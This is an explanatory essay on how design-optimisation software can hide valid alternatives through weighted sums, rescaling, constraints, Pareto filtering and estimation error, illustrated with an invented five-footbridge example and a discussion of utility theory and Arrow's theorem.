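# Keeping valid design alternatives visible when an optimiser does the search

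## What an automated optimiser does with a design problem

Design optimisation uses a computer program to search for good designs. An engineer or architect specifies what can change, what counts as better and which requirements every design must meet. The program generates candidates, calculates how each one performs and uses the results to pick the next candidates. A run may cover thousands of designs. The people choosing a design usually see only one of these or a short list, and the rest stay on the computer. Some of the rest may be sound, and a few may have merits that nobody thought to include in the calculation.

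Several trades now use such searches routinely. Architects run them inside Grasshopper, a visual programming tool for building geometry. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) lists seven optimisers available there, and cites surveys in which most users ran whichever one they knew, with its default settings. In telecommunications, ValizadehAslani, Phatarpekar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCEND*, search for ways to connect the main sites of a fibre network, weighing hardware cost against the homes that cable cuts would disconnect. Manufacturers can buy software for such searches, such as Ansys' optiSLang. *Multi-Objective Optimization*, part of the optiSLang manual, covers searches for one best design and for a set of trade-offs.

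### From a brief to a recommendation

The brief comes in ordinary words, and somebody has to turn it into numbers. *Multi-Objective Optimization Applied to the Design of Sustainable Pedestrian Bridges* (Tres Junior, Yepes and colleagues, 2023) does this for a footbridge with a single span of 17.5 metres, two steel beams and a concrete slab. It uses nine design variables, the quantities that the optimiser may change, including the strength of the concrete, the thickness of the slab and the height of the beams. Each variable has a list of allowed values, and together the nine lists give about 8.6 trillion possible bridges, too many to check them all.

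The objectives are the measured qualities that the search should make as small or as large as possible. Tres Junior and colleagues minimised cost, carbon dioxide from construction, and the vertical acceleration that footsteps cause in the deck. Constraints are the requirements that a design must meet to count as valid, or "feasible" in engineering terms. The constraints for this bridge included strength checks, a sag limit of 1/350 of the span, and an acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s².

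Acceleration is both a constraint and an objective. A constraint is pass or fail, so it gives a bridge that moves at 1.0 m/s² no advantage over one at 2.4. Because acceleration was also an objective, the team could see how much comfort added to the cost. Going from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s² added 7%, and going down to 1.0 added 15%. With the constraint alone, a search for the cheapest bridge would probably have stopped close to 2.5, and the team would not have learnt how little extra a steadier deck costs.

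*Weight Optimization of Steel Tied-Arch Footbridge* describes a search with a narrower brief, which was to minimise the weight of steel subject to checks on strength and static deflection. The paper acknowledges that the search left out pedestrian vibration, comfort and fatigue, and that removing mass from a light footbridge may change how it moves. Such a search could return a bridge that is unpleasant to walk on, and nothing in the output would show it.

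Martins and Ning's textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) treats this stage as where most of the judgement lies. It warns that an optimiser "tends to exploit any weaknesses" in the formulation. For example, without a lower limit on thickness, a search for the lightest structure will arrive at a negative thickness, because that gives a negative weight. Designers also sometimes set limits tighter than physics requires and so rule out a better design that could be built. Martins and Ning therefore advise rechecking any limit that the best design reaches.

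Once the problem is expressed in numbers, the program must calculate how each candidate performs. Formulas were enough for the small footbridge, but larger structures often need finite-element simulation, which divides the structure into many small pieces and solves for the forces and movements across all of them. If a search would need too many of these simulations to be practical, a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, replaces most of them.

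Røstum, Morlier and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder*, built surrogates for the girder of a 70-metre concrete road bridge, with fifteen design variables and nine constraints. They simulated an initial sample of designs spread over the allowed ranges and fitted statistical models to the results. For any untried design the models give a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. From these the program calculates, for cost and for carbon separately:

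constrained expected improvement = expected improvement × probability that the design is valid

Expected improvement is the average gain expected over the best valid design so far. The probability of validity is the product of the probabilities of meeting each constraint, which the method treats as independent. The program picks the candidate that scores highest on the two combined, simulates it in full, adds the result to the data and refits the models. It repeats this until the results settle.

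That product can heavily penalise a design whose validity is uncertain. Suppose the surrogates give a design a 95% chance of passing each of nine checks. The product is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, which cuts the design's promise by more than a third before anyone has simulated it. A valid design may therefore never be simulated.

Røstum and colleagues report savings of roughly 10 to 15% in cost and 20% in carbon compared with a conventional girder. They based that girder on their own experience of bridge practice, so the size of the savings depends on how typical that experience is.

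Once it has results, the program ranks the candidates. Tres Junior and colleagues add a large penalty to the objective values of any bridge that fails a constraint, so that it ranks lower. The program can simply sort the valid designs if there is one objective, but if there are several, it either combines them into a single score or compares the designs objective by objective. A search algorithm then makes new candidates, often by varying or mixing the well-ranked ones, and the program evaluates those.

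Engineers take over when the loop stops. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to give a valid and practical design, and they expect engineers to change the objective, the constraints or the variables and run the search again. They also recommend testing the result with a more accurate simulation or a physical experiment. But engineers can only react to what the run returned, and the optimiser gives no error message when an objective is missing.

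### Five footbridges

In an invented example, a town wants a footbridge over a river that boats use, and five designs meet every constraint.

| Bridge | Cost (million euros) | Carbon (tonnes) | River closure (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, steel truss | 2.0 | 800 | 42 |
| B, steel beam | 2.3 | 620 | 42 |
| C, timber arch built on site | 3.0 | 560 | 42 |
| D, prefabricated timber | 3.1 | 570 | 2 |
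| E, reclaimed steel | 4.0 | 200 | 42 |

The optimiser's model includes cost and carbon but not river closure, which is the number of days boats cannot pass during construction.

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A valid design is Pareto-optimal if no other valid design dominates it. The trade-off front is the set of all Pareto-optimal designs, described by their objective values.

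With two objectives, a designer can quickly find the trade-off front by listing the bridges from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one whose carbon is lower than that of every cheaper bridge. A stays because nothing is cheaper. B stays because it lowers carbon from 800 tonnes to 620, and C stays because it lowers it to 560. D costs more than C and has more carbon, at 570 tonnes, so C dominates it. E is the most expensive but stays because it has only 200 tonnes. The trade-off front is A, B, C and E.

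That verdict is correct on cost and carbon, but it is a poor guide for this town. D costs 100,000 euros more than C and adds 10 tonnes of carbon, but it closes the river for forty fewer days, at 2,500 euros for each day avoided. Plenty of towns with a busy river might pay that, but nobody will know they have the option if the output contains only the front.

Definitions of dominance vary slightly. The one above matches the definition in DESDEO's *A primer on interactive multiobjective optimization*, which introduces a software framework for this kind of search. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a later chapter of Martins and Ning's textbook, requires the dominating design to be better on all objectives. Under that rule, B would not dominate a bridge with the same cost and 700 tonnes of carbon, although nobody who cared only about cost and carbon would choose that bridge. C dominates D under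 both definitions.

Real runs are also less complete than a table of five, because the program can only compare designs that it has evaluated. The true front is often too large to know in full, according to DESDEO's primer. The "front" in a report is therefore an approximation, and it depends on the run's settings. In Tres Junior and colleagues' method, for example, one parameter that the user chooses at the start also sets the number of designs in the final set.

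### When people state their preferences

A trade-off front does not determine which of A, B, C and E the town should build. EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, teaches in its lecture slides that optimisation supplies Pareto-optimal solutions and explicit trade-offs, but not preferences or a unique best solution. Preferences have to come from people, who can state them before, during or after the search.

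Stating preferences beforehand means giving the program weights for the objectives, or target values to aim at. The advantage is fewer simulations. Røstum and colleagues argue that since the client will build only one girder, simulations spent on mapping the whole front are largely wasted, so their method searches for one preferred balance of cost and carbon. In their study, that balance was the program's default, which rescales each objective to the range of values in the designs sampled so far and weights the two equally. Users can change the weights, but if they don't, the search follows a preference that nobody stated.

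Preferences are also hard to set early. According to Ansys' manual, weights require a clear idea of how much each objective matters and how far it can improve, which designers rarely have at an early stage. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014), a paper on delivery planning, adds the stricter condition that methods that fix preferences in advance need an exhaustive set of objectives. The footbridge model does not meet this condition because closure is not among its objectives.

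The opposite approach is to compute an approximation of the whole front and let people choose from it, so that they see real trade-offs before committing, such as the 7% penalty for a steadier deck. This takes more computing, and the choice can be hard. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues, in *Dream Lens* (2018), generated 16,800 designs for a stand to raise a computer monitor, which took four days on ten graphics processors. Some people who heard about the idea told the team they would rather the computer "just pick the best one for me". To make the collection easier to browse, the team kept six stages of each run and removed designs with extreme values, which left 1,242. This trimming was sensible, but removing extreme values can discard unusual designs along with bad ones.

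Interactive methods alternate between searching for designs and asking the decision-maker about their preferences. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) have the decision-maker compare two designs at a time, reasoning that people find it easier to pick the one they prefer than to give a numerical rating. Their program fits a decision tree to the answers. The tree divides the range of objective values into regions, ranks the regions by how much the person seems to like them, and steers the search towards the best. In their tests, the method did better than two rivals at finding the most preferred design, but the rest of its final set was slightly worse on average. According to DESDEO's primer, interactive methods teach people what is attainable, so they can revise a wish that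 turns out to be impossible, but the methods are hard to implement and often need specialised interfaces.

The interactive approach would not help bridge D, although for most purposes it looks the most forgiving because people can correct themselves as they go. Quadt and colleagues' tree can split only on objective values, so it cannot represent a preference for short closures. Choosing afterwards would not help either, because D is not on the Pareto front, and no positive weights on cost and carbon could rank D above C. These approaches rest on an assumption stated in DESDEO's primer, that a decision-maker will always prefer a Pareto-optimal design to one that is not. The assumption is reasonable when the objectives cover everything the decision-maker cares about. If river closure is added as a third objective, all five bridges are Pareto-optimal.

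## Where valid options are lost

A search can lose Bridge C as well as Bridge D. Bridge C is on the trade-off front, but it can never come first under a weighted sum, the simplest way of combining objectives into a single score.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Objectives in different units, such as euros and tonnes, are not directly comparable, so the program usually rescales each one first. A common rule sets the lowest value among the designs to 0 and the highest to 1.

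| Bridge | Rescaled cost | Rescaled carbon | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, steel truss | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| B, steel beam | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.425 |
| C, timber arch built on site | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| D, prefabricated timber | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.583 |
| E, reclaimed steel | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The lowest score wins, so at equal weights the program recommends B. For other weights, let w be the weight on cost:

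score = w × rescaled cost + (1 − w) × rescaled carbon

E wins when w is below about 0.45, B wins from there up to about 0.67, and A wins above that. C never wins because it beats B only when w is below about 0.22 and beats E only when w is above about 0.55, and no weight meets both conditions.

The weights are easier to interpret as prices per tonne of carbon saved. Moving from A to B costs 1,667 euros per tonne, and moving from B to E costs 4,048. Moving from B to C costs 11,667 euros per tonne, because it adds 700,000 euros to the cost and saves only 60 tonnes. Moving from C to E then costs only 2,778 euros per tonne, so anyone willing to pay enough per tonne to prefer C to B should go on to E.

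If the town would pay the same price for every tonne of carbon saved, it loses nothing when C disappears. But if it has only 3.2 million euros to spend, it can't afford E, and C is the lowest-carbon bridge within its budget. Unless someone enters that budget as a limit, no choice of weights will make the optimiser return C for the council to consider.

On a chart with cost along the bottom and carbon up the side, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the first design this line touches as it slides out from the bottom left corner. At C's cost, the straight line joining B and E is at about 447 tonnes, and C lies above it at 560. Whatever its slope, the sliding line therefore reaches B or E (or A) before it reaches C. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for this kind of search, uses the standard terms "supported"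 for a Pareto-optimal point that some weighted sum can select and "unsupported" for one that none can.

A continuous front is convex if no point on it lies behind a straight line between two others. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach all parts of a front only when it is convex. Engineers can rarely count on convexity. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) showed how a front loses it, using a small truss in three layouts with two, four and eight bars. They varied the thickness of the bars to minimise both the volume of material and how far the truss gives under load. Each layout on its own is a convex problem, so they could solve it exactly. The combined front is not convex, because the best layout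 changes along it. At a volume of about 0.07 in their units, the best layout changes from eight bars to four, and at about 0.055 it changes again.

Where two curves like these meet, the combined front usually has a dent, and weighted sums miss the designs in it. The missed designs are therefore often close to the point where the front switches from one kind of structure to another, which is where a designer might most want to compare them.

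A weighted sum can miss more valid options when the variables are whole numbers or choices from a catalogue. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that in linear problems with whole-number variables, most of the efficient solutions may be unsupported. Other problems have fronts small enough for a weighted sum to find. *Harmony Harness* (2026), on automatically improving the software that surrounds an AI agent, reports a benchmark on which the front held two designs early in the search, but by the end one design was best on both objectives.

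A common response is to run the search many times with evenly spaced weights. For the five bridges, the 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99 would return E 45 times, B 21 times and A 33 times, but still never return C.

Even on a convex front, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced designs. Each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope. The slope hardly changes along a nearly straight stretch, so a small change in weight can move the selected design from one end of the stretch to the other. At a sharp bend, many different weights select almost the same design. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried the same 99 weights on a smooth convex curve and found that the selected points bunched near the ends. His formula for the curve implies that any weight above about 0.73 on the first objective returns one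 end and any weight of 0.25 or less returns the other, so about half the runs produce only two designs.

When Frommann repeated the exercise on a curve that bulges the other way, every weight returned an endpoint. *SURF* (2026) reports the same result for two more curves of that type. On those curves, a score based on the largest weighted shortfall, one of the methods that can recover C, found sixteen different points. In a later paper, Das and Dennis proposed a method that turns evenly spaced settings into evenly spaced designs.

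A reviewer should ask for the list of weights and the design each one returned. If the same few designs keep recurring, or a tiny change in weight produces a very different design, other designs may lie between them. Here, moving w from 0.45 to 0.46 changes the result from E to B, which costs 1.7 million euros less and emits 420 tonnes more, a gap large enough to be worth searching directly.

### Rescaling

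The weights in the last example had meaning only because of the rescaling. With equal weights, the full 2 million euro range in cost counted as much as the full 600 tonne range in carbon. This implied a carbon price of about 3,333 euros per tonne, which nobody in the town had chosen.

Suppose the program also evaluates a sixth bridge, which costs 3.5 million euros and emits 2,000 tonnes. It is useless, since A, B, C and D are all cheaper and cleaner, but it widens the carbon range from 600 tonnes to 1,800. B's rescaled carbon falls from 0.70 to 0.23 and A's falls from 1 to 0.33. At equal weights, A now scores 0.167 and B scores 0.192, so A wins. The implied price of carbon has dropped to 1,111 euros per tonne, below the 1,667 euros per tonne it costs to cut emissions by choosing B over A.

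The rescaling rule also affects which design wins. De Weer and colleagues find the best design for each objective separately, then divide each objective by its value at the other objective's best design. For the footbridge, this means dividing cost by E's 4 million euros and carbon by A's 800 tonnes. The sixth bridge would change neither number, which is an advantage. But under this rule equal weights imply 5,000 euros per tonne, and E wins.

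| Rescaling rule | Price of carbon at equal weights (euros per tonne) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 over the five bridges | 3,333 | B |
| 0 to 1 with the useless bridge added | 1,111 | A |
| Divide by the value at the other objective's best design | 5,000 | E |

This matters less when tracing a whole front, as De Weer and colleagues do with their rule, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants one answer and leaves the weights equal because that seems neutral. Frommann points out more generally that people expect weights to express engineering preferences, but a weight's effect depends strongly on how the objectives are scaled and on the shape of the front.

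Some searches, such as the girder search by Røstum and colleagues, rescale the objectives as they run. An extreme design in the initial sample can then change the effect of equal weights at every later step, so two runs with identical settings can lead towards different compromises.

If a report gives weights without the ranges used for scaling, readers can't tell what was traded for what. Converting the weights into a price, such as euros per tonne, gives readers a figure they can object to. A quick test is to delete the worst design from the table, rescale and rank again. If the winner changes, the ranking depended on a design that nobody would build.

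### Limits and penalties

Engineers can avoid weighting the objectives by keeping one and turning the others into limits. De Weer and colleagues describe this as typical practice. For example, a bridge is a compromise between weight, rigidity and stability, so engineers minimise the weight and set limits on the other two.

A hard limit excludes every design that misses it, however narrowly. Suppose the town asks for the cheapest bridge with no more than 600 tonnes of carbon. The search returns C, at 3.0 million euros. It rejects B, which costs 700,000 euros less, because B has 620 tonnes. With C, the town pays an extra 35,000 euros for each of the 20 tonnes it avoids.

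If 600 tonnes is a legal maximum, B is not a valid design and the search correctly excluded it. But if someone chose 600 because it was a round number, the council would probably want to know about B before signing the contract. The council has no reason to ask, because the search returned one valid bridge and so appears to have succeeded.

More extreme limits are easier to notice. De Weer and colleagues point out that a limit below the lowest achievable value leaves the problem with no solution, while a limit above the highest value has no effect. No bridge design would meet a limit of 150 tonnes, for example, so someone would go back and check the brief.

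Many programs apply limits through penalties, which add a charge for each unit of violation to the objective. With the 600-tonne limit, the score might be:

score = cost + penalty rate × tonnes above 600

At a penalty rate of 1,000 euros per tonne, A ranks first with a score of 2.2 million, although it exceeds the limit by 200 tonnes. At 10,000 euros, B ranks first with 2.5 million. C, the cheapest bridge that meets the limit, ranks first only when the rate is above 35,000 euros. Invalid designs can therefore rank above valid ones when the rate is low, while a high rate acts like a hard limit and puts designs that narrowly exceed the limit far down the ranking. The penalty rate is another weight, and readers of the final score cannot tell how much of it is cost and how much is penalty. Frommann left penalties out of his comparison because they add parameters.

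Some scores contain a cut-off that nobody set deliberately. Frommann also tested "desirability" scores, which give each objective a mark between 0 and 1 and multiply the marks together. In the version he used, a design with the worst value on any objective gets a mark of 0 for it, so its total is 0 however good it is elsewhere. Applied to the footbridges, this formula would let C win whenever the weight on cost is below about 0.46. But it would always rule out the cheapest bridge, A, which has the highest carbon, and the cleanest, E, which has the highest cost.

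To check for these losses, a reviewer can list every limit with the person or regulation it came from, then count the designs that failed only that limit and note by how much each one failed. A design like B, which fails a negotiable limit by 3% but saves 23% of the cost, is worth discussing. Where the optimiser uses penalties, the reviewer should ask for the winning design's objective values without the penalty and check each limit separately.

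### Qualities that nobody modelled

Better weights and looser limits would not help with a quality that the model leaves out, such as river closure. If the quality is unrelated to the objectives, the winning design should be about average on it. But many qualities cost money, and a search that minimises cost will tend to remove them, so the winner can be worse on them than a design picked at random. For example, prefabrication makes D score worse on both cost and carbon, and the search for the lightest tied-arch footbridge removed mass that might have kept the deck steady.

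Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger (2022), in *What is redundant and what is not?*, describe how valid options are lost in energy planning. Models of a national or continental power system usually minimise total cost, but decisions about these systems involve many groups, including local communities, whose concerns go well beyond cost. One is where new equipment goes. Two plans can have the same total wind capacity but place it in quite different regions, and people who live near the turbines will care which plan is chosen.

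Lombardi and colleagues also warn that readers confuse the cheapest plan with the only possible one. They say people often claim that a country's energy transition "requires" a large investment in, say, bioenergy, because the cheapest plan includes it. But there may be plans without bioenergy whose extra cost is smaller than the uncertainty in the cost estimates.

Adding carbon as a second objective only partly solves the problem. Lombardi and colleagues argue that the front and the designs close to it may not include every design of interest, since some relevant aims are missing from the model and some may be impossible to model. The team can add river closure, which a contractor can estimate, but this approach works less well for the look of a bridge, or for an objection that residents will only raise once they have seen a drawing.

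Words such as "required" and "unavoidable" in a report based on one best design are a warning sign that valid options may have been lost. A more systematic check is to see whether each concern raised by the people affected, such as in consultation responses, appears among the objectives and constraints. If one is missing, the team can often still calculate how each stored design performs on it. If the designs differ widely, the choice between them was partly accidental.

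### The Pareto filter

The Pareto filter removes every dominated design, however small the difference. C costs about 3% less than D and has about 2% less carbon, so the filter removes D, just as it would if C had half the cost and half the carbon. People often see the filter as the safe alternative to a single score because it needs no weights, but it can still remove designs that are nearly as good as the ones it keeps.

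It can also remove a whole type of design from most of the front. In the truss example, the four-bar layout is best only for volumes between about 0.055 and 0.07. Outside that range another layout beats it on the two objectives, so an engineer who preferred four bars because they are easier to assemble would not see how the two layouts compare.

Valid options can also be lost when designs tie. A concrete bridge might cost 2.3 million euros and emit 620 tonnes, exactly like B. Neither dominates the other, and both are Pareto-optimal. But a front is usually a set of objective values, so the two bridges appear as one point on the chart. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) describes the typical task as finding every such point and at least one design for each. A program can complete that task and return only one of the two bridges, even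 if the other would need less maintenance or suit a local contractor better.

Rounding makes exact ties between designs common. A program that stores cost to the nearest 100,000 euros and carbon to the nearest 10 tonnes will treat many different bridges as equal. Programs that delete "duplicates" should compare the design variables as well as the objective values. De Weer and colleagues distinguish the two by using separate names for the set of efficient designs and the set of those designs' objective values.

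The filter is still useful, since a design that is far worse on every objective needs a very good reason to be kept. But it also removes designs that are only slightly worse than those on the front, and Lombardi and colleagues deliberately look behind the front for such designs. A reviewer can ask how many valid designs went into the filter and how many came out, then request the removed designs that are within, say, 5% of some front design on every objective. For the footbridge, that request brings back D. This only works if the program kept the designs it filtered out. Losses between the archive and the final report are also common, and the next sections return to them.

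### Errors in the score

The cost and carbon figures, treated as correct so far, are estimates, and choosing the best of many estimates introduces further error.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worse than its estimate. They attribute this to selection, which favours options whose values were overestimated.

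*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option is overestimated by zero or more on average when estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, because that is why it was chosen, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, which is overestimated by zero on average because its estimate is unbiased.

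The size of the effect depends on the number of options. For options that are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculated how much better the winner looks than it is:

| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner (standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If ten bridge designs would each cost 3 million euros, and cost estimates have a standard deviation of 5%, or 150,000 euros, the design with the lowest estimate will appear to save about 230,000 euros, although it saves nothing. With a thousand designs, the apparent saving rises to about 3.2 standard deviations, or 480,000 euros, and automated searches often evaluate more designs than that.

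The winning option's value is overestimated most when the options are equally good. The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is more likely to win on merit. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimate seem to shrink faster than it does. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner looks 0.54 standard deviations too good, not 0.22 as first published. The truly best option wins 73% of the time. When the gaps are only a fifth of a standard deviation, it wins 42% of the time, not much better than choosing at random.

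Independent errors are a strong assumption for designs. Smith and Winkler note that estimates often share inputs, and that shared errors make the effect smaller. If the price of steel is higher than expected, it raises the cost of both A and B and may leave their order unchanged, but it affects the timber bridges much less. Rankings are therefore more reliable among designs of the same kind than between kinds, although the choice between kinds is usually the bigger decision.

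Estimation errors also make dominance unreliable. Suppose C is better than D by exactly the amounts in the table, but each cost and carbon estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5%. Over many repeated estimates, C would appear to dominate D only about four times in ten, D would appear to dominate C about one time in eight, and neither would dominate the rest of the time. Whether the filter deletes D is then mostly luck. The same is true of any ranking in which the gaps are smaller than the errors, and in many problems a large number of designs are that close to the best.

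Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior estimate, which is what one would have expected before the analysis. The noisier the estimate, the more it moves towards the prior. If all the designs have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, this lowers the predicted savings without changing the ranking. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which design ranks first, typically by demoting an unusual design whose high score rests on a rough calculation. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions, and it is not clear where a team should get them. The method may also undervalue unusual designs that really are good, because it pulls their estimates towards those of ordinary designs. It seems better to run a few extra simulations of unusual designs than just to mark them down.

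Reviewers should be suspicious of scores printed to four digits with no estimate of error. The most informative check is to re-evaluate the top twenty or so designs with a more accurate, independent method and compare the two rankings. If the original winner's score drops more than the others, part of its lead was error. If the order reshuffles, the team has no good reason to show people only the design that happened to come first.

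## Choosing between one score and several objectives

Most of the losses in the footbridge example came from a badly made score, and a more careful one might avoid them. Whether to use a single score is a separate question, and the case for one is stronger than the faults of weighted sums suggest.

### The case for a single score

In economics, a utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options a person likes better. For a finite list of designs, such a function exists whenever the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two designs, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.

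To prove this, we can give each design one point for every design on the list that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If a town ranks the five bridges D, B, C, A, E, then D gets 5 points, B gets 4, and so on down to 1 for E. This always gives a preferred design the higher score. If the town prefers B to C, then by transitivity B earns a point for every design that C earns one for. B also earns a point for B, which C does not, so B's total is higher.

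Continuous variables, such as the thickness of a slab, allow infinitely many designs, and a third condition, continuity, is then needed. If the town prefers one design to another, it must still do so after a small enough change to either. Strict priorities break this condition. If cost and carbon both vary continuously, no utility function can represent the preferences of a town that always wants the lowest carbon and looks at cost only to break ties.

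When outcomes are uncertain, people usually want to average the score over them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this is justified if preferences between gambles meet similar conditions plus one called independence. Under independence, someone who prefers bridge B to bridge C must also prefer a coin toss between B and some third bridge to a coin toss between C and that same third bridge.

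There are also practical arguments for a single score. An optimiser compares thousands of designs, too many for the council to judge each pair. People also tire of choosing, and some told the Dream Lens team to let the computer pick. But a search loop doesn't need a complete ranking, because it can sort designs by which ones dominate which. Even a search guided by one score can show people designs selected in another way.

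None of this justifies a weighted sum. A town that wants the least carbon it can get for 3.2 million euros ranks the bridges C, D, B, A and then E, which it can't afford. The ranking is complete and transitive, so the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it. No weighted sum of cost and carbon can represent this ranking, because a weighted sum puts the same price on every tonne of carbon and so never ranks C first.

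*On the use of utility theory in engineering design*, a review of applications, notes that the theory places no restriction on the form of the utility function, although designers almost always use additive or multiplicative ones. Even an additive score is more flexible than a weighted sum, because each term can be nonlinear. For example, a score that adds a very large penalty to the carbon figure of any bridge costing more than 3.2 million euros would reproduce this town's ranking exactly.

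Anyone who rejects using a single score, not just a weighted sum, therefore has to show that one of the conditions fails or that there is no single person whose preferences the score could represent.

### Incomplete preferences

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the conditions. Suppose the council compares B with D. D costs 800,000 euros more, closes the river for 40 fewer days and saves 50 tonnes of carbon, and the councillors can't say which they prefer. They might be indifferent, in which case they would choose B if it cost 10,000 euros less. If they still can't say after that discount, they have no settled preference.

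Aumann showed that a utility function can exist even when preferences are incomplete. If the council prefers one bridge to another, the preferred one gets the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Several functions may fit the council's preferences equally well, some with B ahead of D and others with D ahead of B. An optimiser that uses one of them will still rank the two bridges, and nobody reading the output can tell which comparisons came from the council and which came only from the choice of function.

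A deadline can force the town to choose a bridge without creating a preference, and the same council might have chosen the other bridge a week later. The choice therefore need not reveal what the town preferred, although people often argue that it does. A better argument for a single score is that preferences often become complete with more information. Once the harbour master has estimated what a day of closure costs, the councillors may find the comparison easy. This supports a score that people fix after seeing some designs, but many searches need the weights at the start.

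Sometimes the conflict remains when the decision is due. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that a rational person can act without resolving it. They keep every option that is best under at least one valuation they still accept, then choose among those on other grounds, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

Levi treated weighted averages of the conflicting valuations as the possible compromises between them, so his rule does not always support showing people the whole trade-off front. If the valuations are simply cost and carbon, his rule keeps A, B and E and rejects C, as a weighted sum does. C survives only if somebody's valuation is nonlinear, for example because it includes a budget.

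### Several people deciding

A council may lack complete and transitive preferences even when each of its members has them. Suppose three councillors are choosing between B, D and E, and each puts their own price on carbon and on closing the river.

| Councillor | Price per tonne of carbon (euros) | Price per day of closure (euros) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1,000 | 1,000 | B, D, E |
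| Harbour | 5,000 | 30,000 | D, E, B |
| Climate | 5,000 | 1,000 | E, B, D |

Two of the three prefer B to D, two prefer D to E, and two prefer E to B. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the order of the votes decides the result. If the council votes on B against D and then puts the winner against E, it will build E. If it starts with D against E, it will build B.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, set out the five conditions that he wanted a method of combining rankings to meet:

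- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- The method works whatever rankings the members hold.
- If every member prefers one design to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two designs depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member's ranking always becomes the group's.

With three or more designs to rank, no method can always meet all five.

Averaging the councillors' prices would resolve the circular ranking. The averages, about 3,667 euros per tonne and 10,667 euros per day, put B first. But unlike the methods Arrow considered, which use only rankings, averaging uses the strength of each councillor's preferences and assumes that a euro means the same to all three. It also lets councillors gain by exaggerating. If the harbour councillor claimed 60,000 euros a day instead of 30,000, D would come first. McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan note in *Impossible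 by design?* (2017) that nobody has demonstrated such tactics in design teams, but that members of small teams may know each other's preferences well enough to try them.

The circle also requires councillors to disagree in at least two ways. It cannot happen if they consider only cost and carbon and each applies a constant carbon price. For any two bridges on the front, there is a carbon price at which they are equally good. Councillors with a higher price want the cleaner bridge and those with a lower price want the cheaper one, so the councillor with the middle price is always on the winning side. The majority therefore ranks the bridges as that councillor does, without a circle.

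A group can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up on a complete ranking. If it ranks one design above another only when every member does, it meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The trade-off front works in the same way, with objectives in place of members. The group still has to choose among the designs on the front, but the front doesn't make that choice look settled.

### The dispute over Arrow's theorem in engineering

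The design theorist George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that the theorem undermines popular methods such as Quality Function Deployment, which uses scored tables to turn customers' wishes into requirements. *Do design decisions depend on "dictators"?* (Broniatowski, 2017) quotes his main argument. A decision-maker with circular preferences would pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for an orange, and a third to get the apple back, and would then be willing to start again. Hazelrigg believed that virtually all groups have such preferences, and concluded that the project manager should set one utility function for everybody.

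Scott and Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly, because engineers can compare how strongly they prefer one design to another, which voters in Arrow's theorem can't do. They added that preferences on an engineering criterion follow a regular pattern, such as "less is better", and that in voting theory such patterns can rule out circular preferences. Franssen (2005) answered that regularity on each criterion does not carry over to whole designs. Weight and noise may each follow "less is better" but rank the same designs in different orders, so criteria can conflict as voters do.

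Jacobs and colleagues found that the two sides often meant different things. Hazelrigg was combining people's preferences, while Scott and Antonsson were combining measured performance. Jacobs and colleagues restated Arrow's theorem for performance and gathered results on when a combined ranking is possible. Even when performance is measured in kilograms or euros, there is no general method for combining the measurements unless someone can compare a gain on one criterion with a gain on another.

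They make one exception, for measures that are never negative, such as cost and carbon. Multiplying cost by carbon ranks the designs the same way in any units, and it ranks footbridge E first. But this treats a 1% cut in cost as equal to a 1% cut in carbon, which is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight.

Jacobs and colleagues illustrate the risk with three concepts for a production process, here called X, Y and Z, scored in two ways with equal weights.

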